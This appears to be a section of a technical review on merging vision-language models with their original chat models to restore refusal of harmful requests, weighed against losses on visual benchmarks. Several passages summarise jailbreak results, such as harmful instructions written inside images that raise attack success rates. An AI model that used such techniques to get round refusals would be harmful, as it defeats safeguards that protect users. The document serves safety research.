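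Xu and colleagues trained a new vision-language model from Mistral 7B to bring the hidden states of images closer to those of matching captions, without any examples of refusing harmful images. It refused 9% to 31% of harmful images, depending on the category, which is between half and three quarters of Mistral's own rates on captions. The model also received a related text retrieved for each image, and this text may have triggered some of the refusals. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that narrowing the gap between image and text representations during LLaVA-1.5's pretraining improved results on safety benchmarks by up to 16.3%, again without safety data.

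Researchers disagree about how the shift affects refusal. *VLM-Guard* (2025) proposes that it blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested this distinction separately from the model's general tendency to refuse, using Clean, a version of LLaVA-1.5 with no safety examples in its visual training. Adding a blank image cut Clean's refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3%. The model became less likely to refuse requests in general, but its ability to tell harmful from harmless ones barely changed.

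Whether an image raises or lowers refusal also depends on training. The same blank image raised refusals of harmful requests from 87.2% to 95.4% in Mixed, another version of LLaVA-1.5, whose training data included safety examples with images. In LLaVA-1.5 models without such training, an image seems to lower refusal. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues stopped the Clean model from attending to the image tokens, its refusal rate recovered from 29.2% to 55.0%, close to the 61.1% it had on the same requests without an image. Neutral text of the same length had only a small effect, so the longer input was not the main cause of the drop.

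Some evidence also suggests that the two regions are not entirely separate. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the direction associated with refusing text with the shift caused by adding an image. The two were positively related in all 15 configurations tested. This consistency doesn't show how strong the relationship is, but it suggests that restoring text refusal could have some effect on requests with images.

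### Merging a text-trained judge into a vision-language model

The best evidence against a strict ceiling comes from a different skill, judging the quality of answers. A reward model scores answers, and developers use these scores to train chat models toward answers that people prefer. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) merged a reward model trained only on text into Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Both models came from Llama 3.1 8B. The merged model kept the vision-language model's vision encoder and adapter and the reward model's scoring layer.

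They tested it on VL-RewardBench, which has 1,250 examples. Each contains an image, a question and two answers, and the model has to prefer the better answer. Choosing at random scores 50%.

| Model | Accuracy with images (%) | Accuracy without images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision, unmerged | 42.9 | – |
| Text reward model, unmerged | – | 38.9 |
| Merged, weighted average | 51.0 | 39.8 |
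| Merged, task vectors | 57.9 | 44.9 |
| Merged, TIES | 56.2 | 42.7 |
| Merged, DARE and task vectors | 59.7 | 44.5 |
| Merged, DARE and TIES | 57.4 | 45.6 |

Every merged model beat both of the models it came from, and its accuracy dropped by 11 to 15 points without the image, so the merged models had combined a preference learned from text with information from pictures. The gain was largest on questions that test for hallucination, where an answer may mention things that are not in the image. The best merge scored 61.7% on these questions, compared with 38.4% for the vision-language model and 31.4% for the reward model. It also beat a method in which the vision-language model described the image and the reward model then judged the answers, which scored 43.8% overall.

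So a behavior learned from text can extend to images through merging alone, and refusal might too. But the result is limited evidence about refusal, because VL-RewardBench has no category for harmful requests. Both unmerged models also scored below chance, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the weighted average, the method closest to interpolation, reached only 51.0%.

Llama-3.2-Vision also differs from LLaVA in that Meta kept its language model frozen while training the adapter, which feeds image information into the language model through extra attention layers. Visual training therefore had not changed the weights that Li, Lin and colleagues merged. Their reward model added a skill that the vision-language model lacked, whereas merging with an original chat model adds no new skill.

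### Where the harmful content appears

Whether merging could help depends on how the harmful content reaches the model. The content can be in the written request, it can be written inside the image, or it can arise only when a harmless request is combined with a harmless image. Lee and colleagues found that text-only safety training affects these cases differently. They trained Tulu-2-VL on human preferences about safety, once with text-only examples and once with examples that included images.

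| Benchmark (attack success, %) | Harmful content | Before safety training | After text-only training | After training with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SorryBench | Text, no image | 36.9 | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| WildJailbreak | Text, no image | 68.3 | 43.7 | 25.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Split between text and image | 96.0 | 91.7 | 11.0 |
| FigStep | Written inside the image | 94.8 | 87.6 | 21.0 |
| SIUO | Only in the combination | 91.0 | 91.0 | 7.8 |

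Text-only training made the model much safer on text but only slightly safer on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, and it had no effect on SIUO. The researchers strengthened refusal in the weights using text alone, but they did so by training, not merging. The training with images used a different dataset, so comparing the two columns does not isolate the effect of the images.

**Harm stated in the text.** Merging has the best chance here, because the backbone receives the harmful words in the form that the chat model learned to refuse. The image may still make the model less willing to refuse, as it did for LLaVA-1.5 Clean, and restoring the chat model's caution could offset that. The offset has a price, which one can estimate from the signal detection model that Zhang, Feng and colleagues used. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

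$$z(H) = \tfrac{1}{2}d' - c, \qquad z(F) = -\tfrac{1}{2}d' - c$$

where d′ measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests and c is its threshold for refusing. For LLaVA-1.5 Clean, d′ was 1.11 and c was 0.25 without an image. A blank image raised c by 0.85. Suppose merging lowered c by the same amount and left d′ unchanged. The model would again refuse about 62% of harmful requests with an image. Without one, it would refuse 88% of harmful requests, but its refusals of harmless ones would rise from 21% to 52%. These harmless requests came from a benchmark that deliberately makes them sound risky, so the cost in ordinary use should be smaller. Merging would do better if it also improved d′, but no one has measured that.

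When a harmful request is written inside an image, the model has to read it and then respond as it would to a typed request. Text-based methods often fail at the second step. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), which introduced the VLGuard dataset, training on text-only safety data improved safety on typed requests but not on FigStep. Newer reasoning models have the same weakness. *Safe in Its Own Words* gave three of them written safety guidance and presented 100 harmful instructions either as text or inside an image. Moving the instructions into the image raised the attack success rate from 0.0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT and from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision.

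Merging might therefore slightly lower the attack success rate on such images, as freezing the safety layers did for images overall. A developer should check the reason for any drop. If merging makes the model worse at reading text in images, FigStep attacks will fail more often because the model can't make out the instructions, and a model built the same way but better at reading such text would still follow them.

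Merging is least likely to help when harm arises only from the combination of request and image, because neither alone contains anything that the chat model learned to refuse. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) argues that recognising such cases takes some reasoning, and that existing safety fine-tuning is not enough.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, traced where this recognition fails. They built pairs of inputs that differ in one word or one small part of the image. In one pair, the question "Can I cross now?" appears with a green traffic light in one picture and a red one in the other. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to judge whether each combination of image and text was safe. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model wrongly judged an unsafe image safe, it still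 correctly answered a direct question about the hazard, such as whether the light was red.

The final judgment used almost the same direction in the hidden states whether the decisive detail was in the text or the image, which counts against a complete separation between the two. The failure occurred before that judgment. When a model missed a hazard that it could identify, the hidden states of the words after the image moved only 9% to 20% as far toward "unsafe" as in the cases it judged correctly. Increasing those words' attention to the relevant parts of the image corrected 32 of 59 misses.

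Merging back toward a chat model would not strengthen that connection, because the chat model never learned to take information from images. Merging may not supply the missing judgment either. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues replaced the images with captions in 57 pairs that differed by one word, the three models judged only 42, 38 and 24 pairs correctly, slightly fewer than with the images. The models often failed to recognise the danger even when the whole situation was in text.

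## What does merging cost on visual benchmarks?

Several groups have merged vision-language models with text models, usually the ones they started from, and compared visual scores before and after. None of them measured refusal, so their results show how much visual ability a model can lose in a merge, but not how much safety it would regain. Some visual scores rose and others stayed the same, but on some tests the merged model failed almost completely.

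### Aya Vision

Dash and colleagues tested mixing weights from α = 1 down to 0.3 on the 8-billion-parameter Aya Vision model in seven languages. Text and visual ability both improved as the chat model's share grew. Below α = 0.6, the win rate on text prompts kept climbing while the win rate on prompts with images levelled off. On benchmarks with short, fixed answers, text scores rose quickly until α = 0.5 and little after that, while visual scores rose slightly. They report no drop in visual ability anywhere in this range, so the results don't show at what point merging starts to reduce it.

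At the paper's chosen value of 0.4, the judge preferred the 8B model's answers about images to Pangea-7B's 70.0% of the time, up from 58.1% before merging. This gain of 11.9 points is 20.5% of the starting value. Moving from the 8B to the 32B model added less (9.1 points), and better training data added more (17.2 points). In the experiment that compares merging with adding text data, the unmerged model's win rate was 51.6%, so results for similar models can differ by several points. The gain from merging is larger than this 6.5-point difference.

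On text prompts, the unmerged model beat Pangea-7B 50.2% of the time. The paper reports that merging raised this win rate by up to 50.2% in relative terms, which would put the merged model at about 75%. The merged 8B model still fell short of its original chat model's win rate by 5.9% in a direct comparison. Compared with their own starting models, Molmo-7B fell short by 44.1%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 22.1% and Pangea-7B by 16.4%. Those three models were also trained differently, so the merged model's smaller shortfall can't be credited to merging alone.

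The evidence that a merge can preserve visual benchmark scores comes from the 8B model. Dash and colleagues also used α = 0.4 for the 32B model, but they ran no separate sweep for it and report no scores for an unmerged version.

### Why win rates and multiple-choice scores disagree

Merging raised Aya Vision's visual win rate by 11.9 points but raised its multiple-choice scores only slightly. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. In open-ended conversations about images, the judge preferred the merged 8B model to Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 52.7% of cases and Qwen in 37.7%. But Qwen scored 73.2% on CVQA, a set of visual questions from many cultures, compared with 61.9% for Aya Vision. Pangea-7B also scored higher than Aya Vision on the college-level test xMMMU (44.0% against 39.9%), although it lost most of the open-ended comparisons.

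Part of the reason is that many visual benchmarks accept only answers in a set form, so a model that writes "0.5" where the key has "1/2" gets no credit. Dash and colleagues therefore kept some of the original benchmark-style data in their training mix, but limited its share because terse answers made the model worse at conversation. The judge, another language model, reads the whole answer and can reward fluency and detail as well as accuracy.

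Merging restores the chat model's writing style, in this case across 23 languages, so it could raise the win rate on image prompts without improving the model's visual perception. Multiple-choice scores are a better measure of perception, but they can understate it if a merged model starts giving correct answers in the wrong format.

### The cost at each mixing weight

*Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* provides the clearest measurements of how much merging reduces visual performance. In it, researchers at Intel Labs merged three LLaVA models with the chat models they came from, using the trimming step of TIES, and tested them on eight language benchmarks and five visual scores. The paper defines alpha as the text model's share. The table converts this to the share of the vision-tuned weights, which applies only to the weights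 that survived trimming. The results in the table are for LLaVA-1.6, built on Mistral 7B. GQA contains questions about objects and their relations in photographs, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photos.

| Mixing weight α | Language average (%) | GQA (%) | MMBench (%) | VizWiz (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmerged) | 56.0 | 55.1 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| 0.95 | 58.2 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
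| 0.9 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 0.5 | 58.8 | 14.1 | 46.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.1 | 58.6 | 0.0 | 37.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.7 |
| Original Mistral | 58.5 | – | – | – |

Taking 5% from Mistral recovered nearly nine tenths of the lost language ability, and taking 10% raised it above its original level. By α = 0.5, two of the visual scores had collapsed. Lee and colleagues' experiment showed that average language scores are a poor guide to refusal, so a developer can't assume that stopping at α = 0.9, which would keep most of the model's vision, would also restore refusal.

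The scores at both ends of the table probably exaggerate what happened to vision. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PlaM*, blocked every layer of LLaVA-1.5 from attending to the image, and the model still scored 32.2% on GQA because many of the questions are guessable. The merged model that scored zero on GQA has therefore most likely stopped answering in the short form that the benchmark accepts. It still scored 37% on MMBench, compared with 15.5% for LLaVA-1.5 without access to the image, so it could probably still make some use of pictures.

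The jump on MMBench from 40.6% to 66.3% also looks too good, because a 5% change in some of the weights is unlikely to improve a model's understanding of images that much. In the same study, the Intel researchers' score for LLaVA-1.5 on English MMBench rose from 50.2% to 62.6% after a 5% merge. Wang and colleagues got 64.0% for the unmerged model with the same evaluation library. Something in the Intel researchers' setup, perhaps the answer format, seems to have lowered the unmerged models' scores, and a slight merge may have fixed that problem instead of improving vision.

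Comparing the two lightest merges avoids the doubtful baselines. Raising the text model's share from 5% to 10% lowered 13 of the 15 scores (five visual scores for each of the three LLaVA models). On GQA, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 61.9% unmerged to 59.5% at α = 0.95 and 57.5% at α = 0.9. This is a real loss, even though these mixing weights are much closer to 1 than the 0.4 that Dash and colleagues used.

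Trimming may explain why these models lost their visual ability so early, because the method resets the largest weight changes first. The Intel researchers blamed those changes for the damage to language, whereas Yu and Ananiadou think they hold most of the visual ability. Yu and Ananiadou's plain interpolation of another Mistral-based model did not lower its average visual accuracy, which fits their account better.

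The published formula also seems inconsistent with the results, which matters to anyone reproducing the method. It defines the task vector as the vision-tuned weights minus the text model's, then adds a multiple of that vector to the vision-tuned model. This would move the weights further from the text model. But the merged models' language scores approach Mistral's, so the software evidently moved the weights toward the text model.

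### A costly merge with plain interpolation

Plain interpolation can also lower visual benchmark scores. Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization*, followed the Aya Vision method with a model built on Salamandra-7B-instruct, a chat model trained on 35 European languages. They wanted to stop it from answering in English when the user wrote in another language. They mixed multilingual text into the visual training, then merged the resulting model with the original chat model.

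| Measure (%) | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the right language, German | 88.7 | 94.1 |
| Answers in the right language, Russian | 52.9 | 92.4 |
| AI2D (questions about diagrams) | 75.4 | 57.2 |
| MMStar (questions that require the image) | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 33.6 | 34.1 |

The merge made the model much more likely to answer in the right language, but its score fell 18 points on diagrams and almost 7 on MMStar. Its captions also matched the reference captions less well in every language where both models were scored. Pikabea and colleagues also tried 75:25 ratios in both directions and interpolation along an arc, but no version was best at everything.

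AI2D counts only exact matches, so some of the 18 points may reflect changes in format. That explanation works less well for MMStar, which is multiple choice. The researchers suggest that merging disturbed the visual representations the model had learned. This is plausible because, unlike Dash and colleagues, who kept Aya Vision's vision encoder frozen, Pikabea and colleagues trained theirs together with the backbone for at least part of the process. Their merge moved the backbone back toward its old weights but left the encoder and connector unchanged, so the backbone may no longer have matched them, though neither group tested this.

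*Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* found that merging caused little loss of visual performance in six-layer models trained from scratch on a small dataset. This is weak evidence for large models. The visual test is to choose which of two captions fits a picture, and the best comparable models scored only about 56%, where guessing gives 50%, so there was little visual ability to lose.

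### Merging only the late layers

A developer doesn't have to use one mixing weight for the whole backbone. PlaM, the method of Wang and colleagues, leaves the early layers alone and merges only from a chosen layer to the last. Within those layers it changes only the attention weights, which control how each token draws on the others. For each merged layer,

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \lambda_1 W_{\text{text}} + \lambda_2 W_{\text{vis}}$$

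When the two coefficients add up to 1, λ₂ is the mixing weight α. Often they add up to more or less than 1, and the method then also makes the weights larger or smaller overall. The researchers compared late merging with merging the early, middle and all layers. The table gives the change from the unmerged model in percentage points.

| Layers merged | LLaVA-1.5-7B, English MMBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B, RealWorldQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, English MMBench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RealWorldQA |
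|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −1.2 | −3.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Middle | −3.6 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| All | −7.9 | −7.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Late (PlaM) | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Merging all layers sharply lowered LLaVA-1.5's scores but barely lowered Qwen2.5-VL's. On the Chinese version of MMBench, LLaVA-1.5 lost 14.4 points, more than Lee and colleagues' Vicuna merge lost in visual accuracy. Late merging raised the scores of all five models in the study on every benchmark, mostly by less than two points. The largest gain was 4.6 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on RealWorldQA.

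These gains probably overstate the benefit of merging because Wang and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each model and benchmark. For LLaVA-1.5 alone, the first merged layer ranged from 16 to 29 out of 32, and the text model's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.6. No single merged model achieved all the LLaVA gains in the table. Trying many settings on a test and keeping the best will also produce some improvement by luck, and LLaVA's 0.26-point gain on RealWorldQA amounts to two questions out of 765. The fairest conclusion is that merging late attention weights does little harm to visual performance. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose by a point even though its best setting gave the text model a coefficient of 0.9 and the vision-tuned model only 0.2.

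The paper lists coefficients only for late merging, so it is unclear how strong the merge behind LLaVA-1.5's eight-point loss was. The merge partner is also uncertain. The researchers name it as "LLaMA-7B", but LLaVA-1.5 started from Vicuna 1.5, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA-2. If they used a LLaMA base model, the merge undid chat training as well as visual training, which might explain part of the loss. The merge would also be a poor test of safety, since a base model has no trained refusals to restore. Of the five partners, only the one for Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a name that marks it as instruction-tuned.

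### Why might a visual score rise?

Surprisingly, adding back weights from a model never trained on images improves answers about images. The Intel researchers suggest that visual questions also require language reasoning, which visual training had weakened. For example, a model may read every number on a chart correctly and still get the sum wrong.

The best support for this comes from *Bring Reason to Vision* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They merged vision-language models with text models trained for mathematics, not with the original chat model, so they were adding a skill as well as restoring one. With 90% of the weights from a LLaVA model built on Llama 3 and 10% from a maths model, accuracy on the mathematical part of the visual benchmark MathVista rose from 25.4% to 28.9%, while accuracy on its general visual questions fell from 51.7% to 48.7%. The tasks that improved most were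 also those where the answers grew longest. Answers on geometry and algebra became more than two and a half times as long, while answers to ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed in length. The merged model was working through problems in more steps, and there is no sign that its perception of images improved.

Wang and colleagues propose that merging also improves how the model uses the image. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of attention from the question's words to the image rose from about 0.1 to 0.3 after merging. In one example, the merged LLaVA-1.5's attention was concentrated on two metal rings, and it correctly judged them to be the same size. The original model's attention was spread across the picture, and it answered incorrectly. But the researchers acknowledge that more attention to an image doesn't guarantee better reasoning about it. Attention and scores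 rose together, but the measurements don't show that one caused the other.

Some gains may have less interesting causes. Averaging weights can reduce overfitting, as it seems to have done when Wortsman and colleagues improved CLIP's accuracy on the task they had fine-tuned it for. A merge can also fix the format of the answers, raise a judge's score through better prose, or benefit from settings chosen on the test itself. None of these studies separates these explanations. Rerunning the benchmark without the images would help, because any gain that remained would have to come from language or format.

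### The layers that read images and the layers that refuse

For refusal, the question is whether the layers that can be merged with little visual loss are also the ones that restore it. Chen and colleagues looked for the layers that matter most to vision by replacing parts of LLaVA with the corresponding parts of LLaMA, layer by layer. Replacing early layers reduced performance on general visual questions more than replacing late ones. Performance on mathematical questions about images improved consistently, which suggests that visual training had weakened the model's reasoning. In a separate test, they found that the maths model contributed mainly through the middle and late layers. They present these as broad regions, and their results don't give an exact boundary.

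The masking experiment by Wang and colleagues gives finer detail for LLaVA-1.5. They let the model attend to the image up to a certain layer and blocked that attention from there on. If a score barely drops, the model had already extracted the image information required for the task. The table groups their results by the layers that Lee and colleagues froze, counting from 0 as they did.

| Layers with access to the image | English MMBench (%) | POPE (%) | RealWorldQA (%) | GQA (%) |
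|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 54.2 | 35.8 | 32.2 |
| 0–5 | 22.9 | 50.9 | 44.3 | 40.0 |
| 0–14 | 64.0 | 86.9 | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| 0–31 (all) | 64.0 | 87.0 | 56.1 | 61.9 |

On MMBench and POPE, the model extracted nearly all the image information it needed by layer 14, most of it in layers 6 to 14. Lee and colleagues preserved some refusal by freezing these same nine "safety layers". Only performance on GQA improved much with access to the image in later layers.

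This makes it hard to restore refusal without losing visual ability. In its widest setting for LLaVA-1.5, PlaM merges layers 15 to 31 in the same numbering. When Lee and colleagues kept those layers at the chat model's weights during visual training, the attack success rate on text did not fall. Merging only the late layers may therefore preserve almost all visual ability but restore almost no refusal. Merging layers 6 to 14 looks more promising for safety, but it would change the layers where the model does most of its visual processing.

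The conflict may be milder than the table suggests. Masking shows where the model uses the image, but not how much visual training had to change the weights there. The connector was first trained with an unchanged chat model, so the original weights in those layers can probably process some image information already. Merging LLaVA-1.5's middle layers lowered its score by 3.6 points on MMBench and 5.1 on RealWorldQA, far less than masking the image in those layers would suggest, though the merging strength is unknown. Freezing layers during training also differs from merging them afterwards, because the other layers can adapt to frozen ones.

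The layer numbers shouldn't be applied to other models either. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the MMBench score didn't level off until about layer 17, and merging the middle layers barely reduced visual accuracy. The evidence on safety layers comes from LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna, so refusal in Qwen may depend on different layers. No published study appears to have merged only the safety layers of a vision-language model with those of its original chat model and then measured both refusal and visual accuracy.

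## When does merging fail?

Merging a vision-language model with its original chat model can produce a model that no longer works, or one that works but has regained little refusal or become less accurate about images. The first kind of failure is easy to spot. *DiM³* (2026) compares ways of merging multilingual text models into vision-language models. In one test, a LLaVA-1.5 model merged using PCB-Merging scored exactly zero in all 16 languages. The same model averaged 0.244 when merged using task arithmetic, compared with 0.246 before merging, and PCB-Merging did about as well as TIES in the paper's other comparisons. A zero in every language probably means that the model's output has broken down, which a developer can confirm by reading a few answers.

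### Partners that don't match

Averaging requires every weight to have a counterpart of the same shape, so a different architecture usually stops the script with an error. A different vocabulary may not cause an error, but if the two tokenizers assign row 5,000 of the embedding table to different words, the script will average the embeddings of unrelated words. In their reward model merge, Li, Lin and colleagues handled unshared tokens by keeping the embedding from whichever model had the token. This requires matching rows by token rather than by position, so it makes sense to compare the two token lists before merging.

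Merging fails when the two models come from separate pretraining runs, because averaging their weights blends unrelated features. This mismatch is the hardest to notice when the models have the same shapes and vocabulary. A quick check is to measure the cosine similarity between corresponding weight matrices, which should be close to zero for unrelated models. *Bring Back Language to Actions* found values of about 0.65 to 0.85 even between a vision-language model and a heavily retrained descendant.

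### No aligned original

Some developers start visual training from a raw pretrained model, which has no trained refusals for a merge to restore. A possible substitute is a sibling, meaning a chat model that someone else trained from the same pretrained weights. *VFA* merges siblings in this way to add languages. If v is the change from visual training and c the change from chat training, the merge gives

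$$\alpha(\theta_{\text{pre}} + v) + (1-\alpha)(\theta_{\text{pre}} + c) = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha v + (1-\alpha)c$$

An ordinary merge with the original chat model keeps the chat training at full strength for every α, because both models contain it. A merge with a sibling scales it down. At α = 0.5, the merged model keeps only half of the chat training's effect on each weight, which may not be enough for reliable refusal. A developer could add v and c at full strength instead, but *VFA* did not measure refusal, so no safety result supports either option.

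Models that learn from images from the start pose a related problem. InternVL3, for example, learns from multimodal and text-only data together in a single pretraining stage, according to *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2026). Any safety training comes after that stage, so there is no checkpoint that refuses harmful text but has not yet learned from images. No one appears to have published a merge of such a model with a text-only chat model. If a team fine-tunes the released model and weakens its refusals, it may still be useful to merge back toward the released version, which already handles images.

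Merging works poorly even with the vision-language model's own original chat model if that chat model refuses too few harmful requests, as Zhu and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL showed. Testing both models on the same harmful requests before merging takes little effort and would show whether the chat model is clearly safer than the vision-language model.

### Too much training between the checkpoints

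The more training moves the weights away from those of the original chat model, the less likely it is that models on the straight line between the two will work well. The closest direct evidence comes from Pikabea and colleagues, whose visual training was unusually heavy. They trained the whole model, including the backbone, on about 8.5 million visual examples, compared with roughly 600,000 image instructions for LLaVA-1.5. The table shows linear merges of their model with the original chat model. The second column is an average over five languages other than English.

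| Mixing weight α | Answers in the right language (%) | AI2D (%) | MMStar (%) | RealWorldQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmerged) | 82.4 | 75.4 | 48.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.75 | 86.0 | 72.5 | 47.1 | 56.0 |
| 0.5 | 94.2 | 57.0 | 42.1 | 52.0 |
| 0.25 | 99.4 | 41.8 | 32.6 | 37.4 |

At α = 0.75, the merged model lost little visual ability but recovered only a small part of the lost language behavior. The largest visual losses came at 0.5 and below. The 0.4 that worked for Aya Vision would have been a bad choice here, so copying a mixing weight from another project is risky.

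In the same experiments, an equal merge recovered much less of a behavior when visual training had almost erased it. Pikabea and colleagues also merged versions of the model whose visual training included different amounts of multilingual text.

| Multilingual text in visual training | Right language, before merging (%) | Right language, after merging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 24.8 |
| Last stage only | 38.6 | 78.4 |
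| Last three stages | 82.4 | 94.9 |

Without any multilingual text, the merge recovered only about a fifth of what the model had lost. If refusal behaves the same way, a model that has almost stopped refusing would need a much lower α and would lose more of its visual ability. But refusal may behave differently from language choice, and these percentages come from a single family of models.

Studies of text models also find that training length affects merging. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) argues that overtraining specialised models harms the merged result. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the best training length depends on the merging method. Simple averaging worked best with undertrained models, while TIES, alone or combined with DARE, worked best with overfitted ones. Both studies merged several specialists with each other, not with the original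 chat model, but their results suggest saving checkpoints throughout visual training, since an earlier one may merge better than the last.

### Why one coefficient failed for robot models

Merging fails most clearly in models that control robots. *Bring Back Language to Actions* started with PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and two robot models that other researchers had trained from it, π0-FAST and π0.5. Robot training had destroyed most of PaliGemma's ability to describe pictures. In response to one request for a caption, the unmerged π0.5 repeated a single word.

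The table gives caption quality (ROUGE-L, out of 100) and the average success rate on three sets of simulated robot tasks. α is the share of the robot-trained weights.

| Model | Caption quality | Robot success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 33.6 | 0 |
| π0-FAST, unmerged | 1.2 | 80.0 |
| π0-FAST, average at α = 0.3 | 14.6 | 0 |
| π0-FAST, average at α = 0.5 | 8.3 | 0 |
| π0-FAST, average at α = 0.9 | 2.1 | 11.7 |
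| π0-FAST, DARE | 10.4 | 0 |
| π0-FAST, SLERP | 9.9 | 0 |
| π0-FAST, learned coefficient per component | 18.6 | 71.4 |
| π0.5, unmerged | 9.4 | 91.3 |
| π0.5, learned coefficient per layer | 28.1 | 4.3 |
| π0.5, learned coefficient per component | 29.5 | 90.2 |

Averaging the weights of PaliGemma and π0-FAST equally produced a model that scored well below the average of the two models' scores. Its caption quality was 8.3 and its success rate was 0%, compared with averages of about 17 and 40%. In any merge, if the halfway model scores well below the average of the two original models on both abilities, no value of α is likely to give a good result.

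The method that worked divides each weight change into parts and decides separately how much of each part to keep. For every weight matrix, the researchers subtracted PaliGemma's weights from the robot model's and applied singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into components ordered by size. Each component k then gets its own coefficient between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$$

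θ_VLM is PaliGemma's weights, σ_k is the size of a component, and u_k and v_k give its direction. If all the α_k are equal, the formula reduces to plain interpolation. The researchers learned about 380,000 coefficients by gradient descent while keeping both models' weights fixed. The objective rewarded good captions and correct actions and penalised departures from either original model's outputs. Training took about three hours on one H100.

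The learned coefficients suggest that a single coefficient was not enough because it has to scale large and small changes equally. One coefficient per layer has the same limitation, since each layer contains both. The learned coefficients were close to 0 for the largest components and between 0.65 and 0.8 for many of the smaller ones. The merged model therefore discarded most of the largest changes, which had evidently done much of the damage to language, and kept the many small changes that robot control depended on. Keeping only the 16 largest components of each matrix left robot success at 0%, and success exceeded 90% only with 1,024 or more.

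This is only an analogy for restoring refusal, because visual instruction tuning probably changes a model less than robot training does. The merge partner was also a vision-language model, and the researchers measured captions rather than refusals. Aya Vision shows that one merging coefficient can be enough after visual training.

When the researchers removed the term for correct actions from the objective, caption quality rose to 34.6 but robot success fell to 0%. If the method were adapted to refusal, coefficients learned only from refusals would probably move toward the chat model in the same way and harm the model's vision, so the objective would need examples of both refusals and visual tasks.

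### Conflicts that build up through the layers

A merge can also fail because changes in early layers alter what later layers receive. The best coefficient for one part of a model therefore depends on the coefficients everywhere else, as Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing and Coordinating Cross-Layer Influence for Multimodal Model Merging*. Coefficients that are each chosen well for a single layer may not give a good model when combined.

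*MergeVLA* (2025) merged four versions of the robot model OpenVLA, each trained for different tasks, starting with the first of its 32 language blocks and adding more one at a time. The model still succeeded at about 80% of its tasks with up to eight blocks merged, but failed completely with more than 21. The paper concludes that conflicts between the versions grow with depth. However, the deeper merges also included more blocks, so the experiment doesn't show whether depth or the number of merged blocks caused the failure.

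LLaVA-1.5 lost far more visual accuracy when Wang, Liu and colleagues merged all its layers than when they merged only the late ones, so the layers that are harmful to merge are not the same in every model. Merging more layers in stages and testing after each addition would show where a particular model starts to lose accuracy.

### More hallucination

A merged model can keep its benchmark scores and still describe things that aren't in the picture. In *MergeHEIR*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained four specialists from the same vision-language model, one each for charts, geometry, reading text and general visual questions. They merged the specialists using eight methods and measured hallucination with AMBER, a benchmark that checks descriptions of images. Every merged model hallucinated more often than its specialists on average. The mean rate rose from 33.5% for the specialists to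 54.4% for the merged models with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and from 20.8% to 25.4% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Ordinary visual benchmarks would not have revealed how much the merging methods differ in hallucination. The eight merges of the 3B model averaged between 60.6% and 61.1% on seven visual tasks, but their hallucination rates ranged from 41.0% to 59.6%. One hallucination test may not be enough either, because the merge with the lowest rate on AMBER had the highest rate on Object HalBench, another test of invented objects.

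All the specialists used the same frozen vision encoder, so merging did not change the encoded image. Li, Fang and colleagues therefore suggest that merging disrupts how the language backbone uses the image, but they did not test this interpretation directly.

The finding applies only partly to a merge with the original chat model. Merging four specialists combines four sets of changes that can conflict, while merging back only scales down one set. The comparison was also with the specialists, not with the model they all came from. But merging back also changes how the backbone uses the image, so it could cause the same kind of damage. Late-layer merging slightly raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's POPE score, so more hallucination isn't inevitable. Running AMBER and POPE before and after merging would show whether it increases hallucination in a particular model.

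As a remedy, Li, Fang and colleagues train the merged model further on 10,000 pairs of accurate and hallucinated answers. To protect existing skills, their method, also named MergeHEIR, records the inputs to each layer on 500 examples per task and finds directions in which those inputs have only small components. Every five training steps, it removes any part of the accumulated weight change that lies outside those directions.

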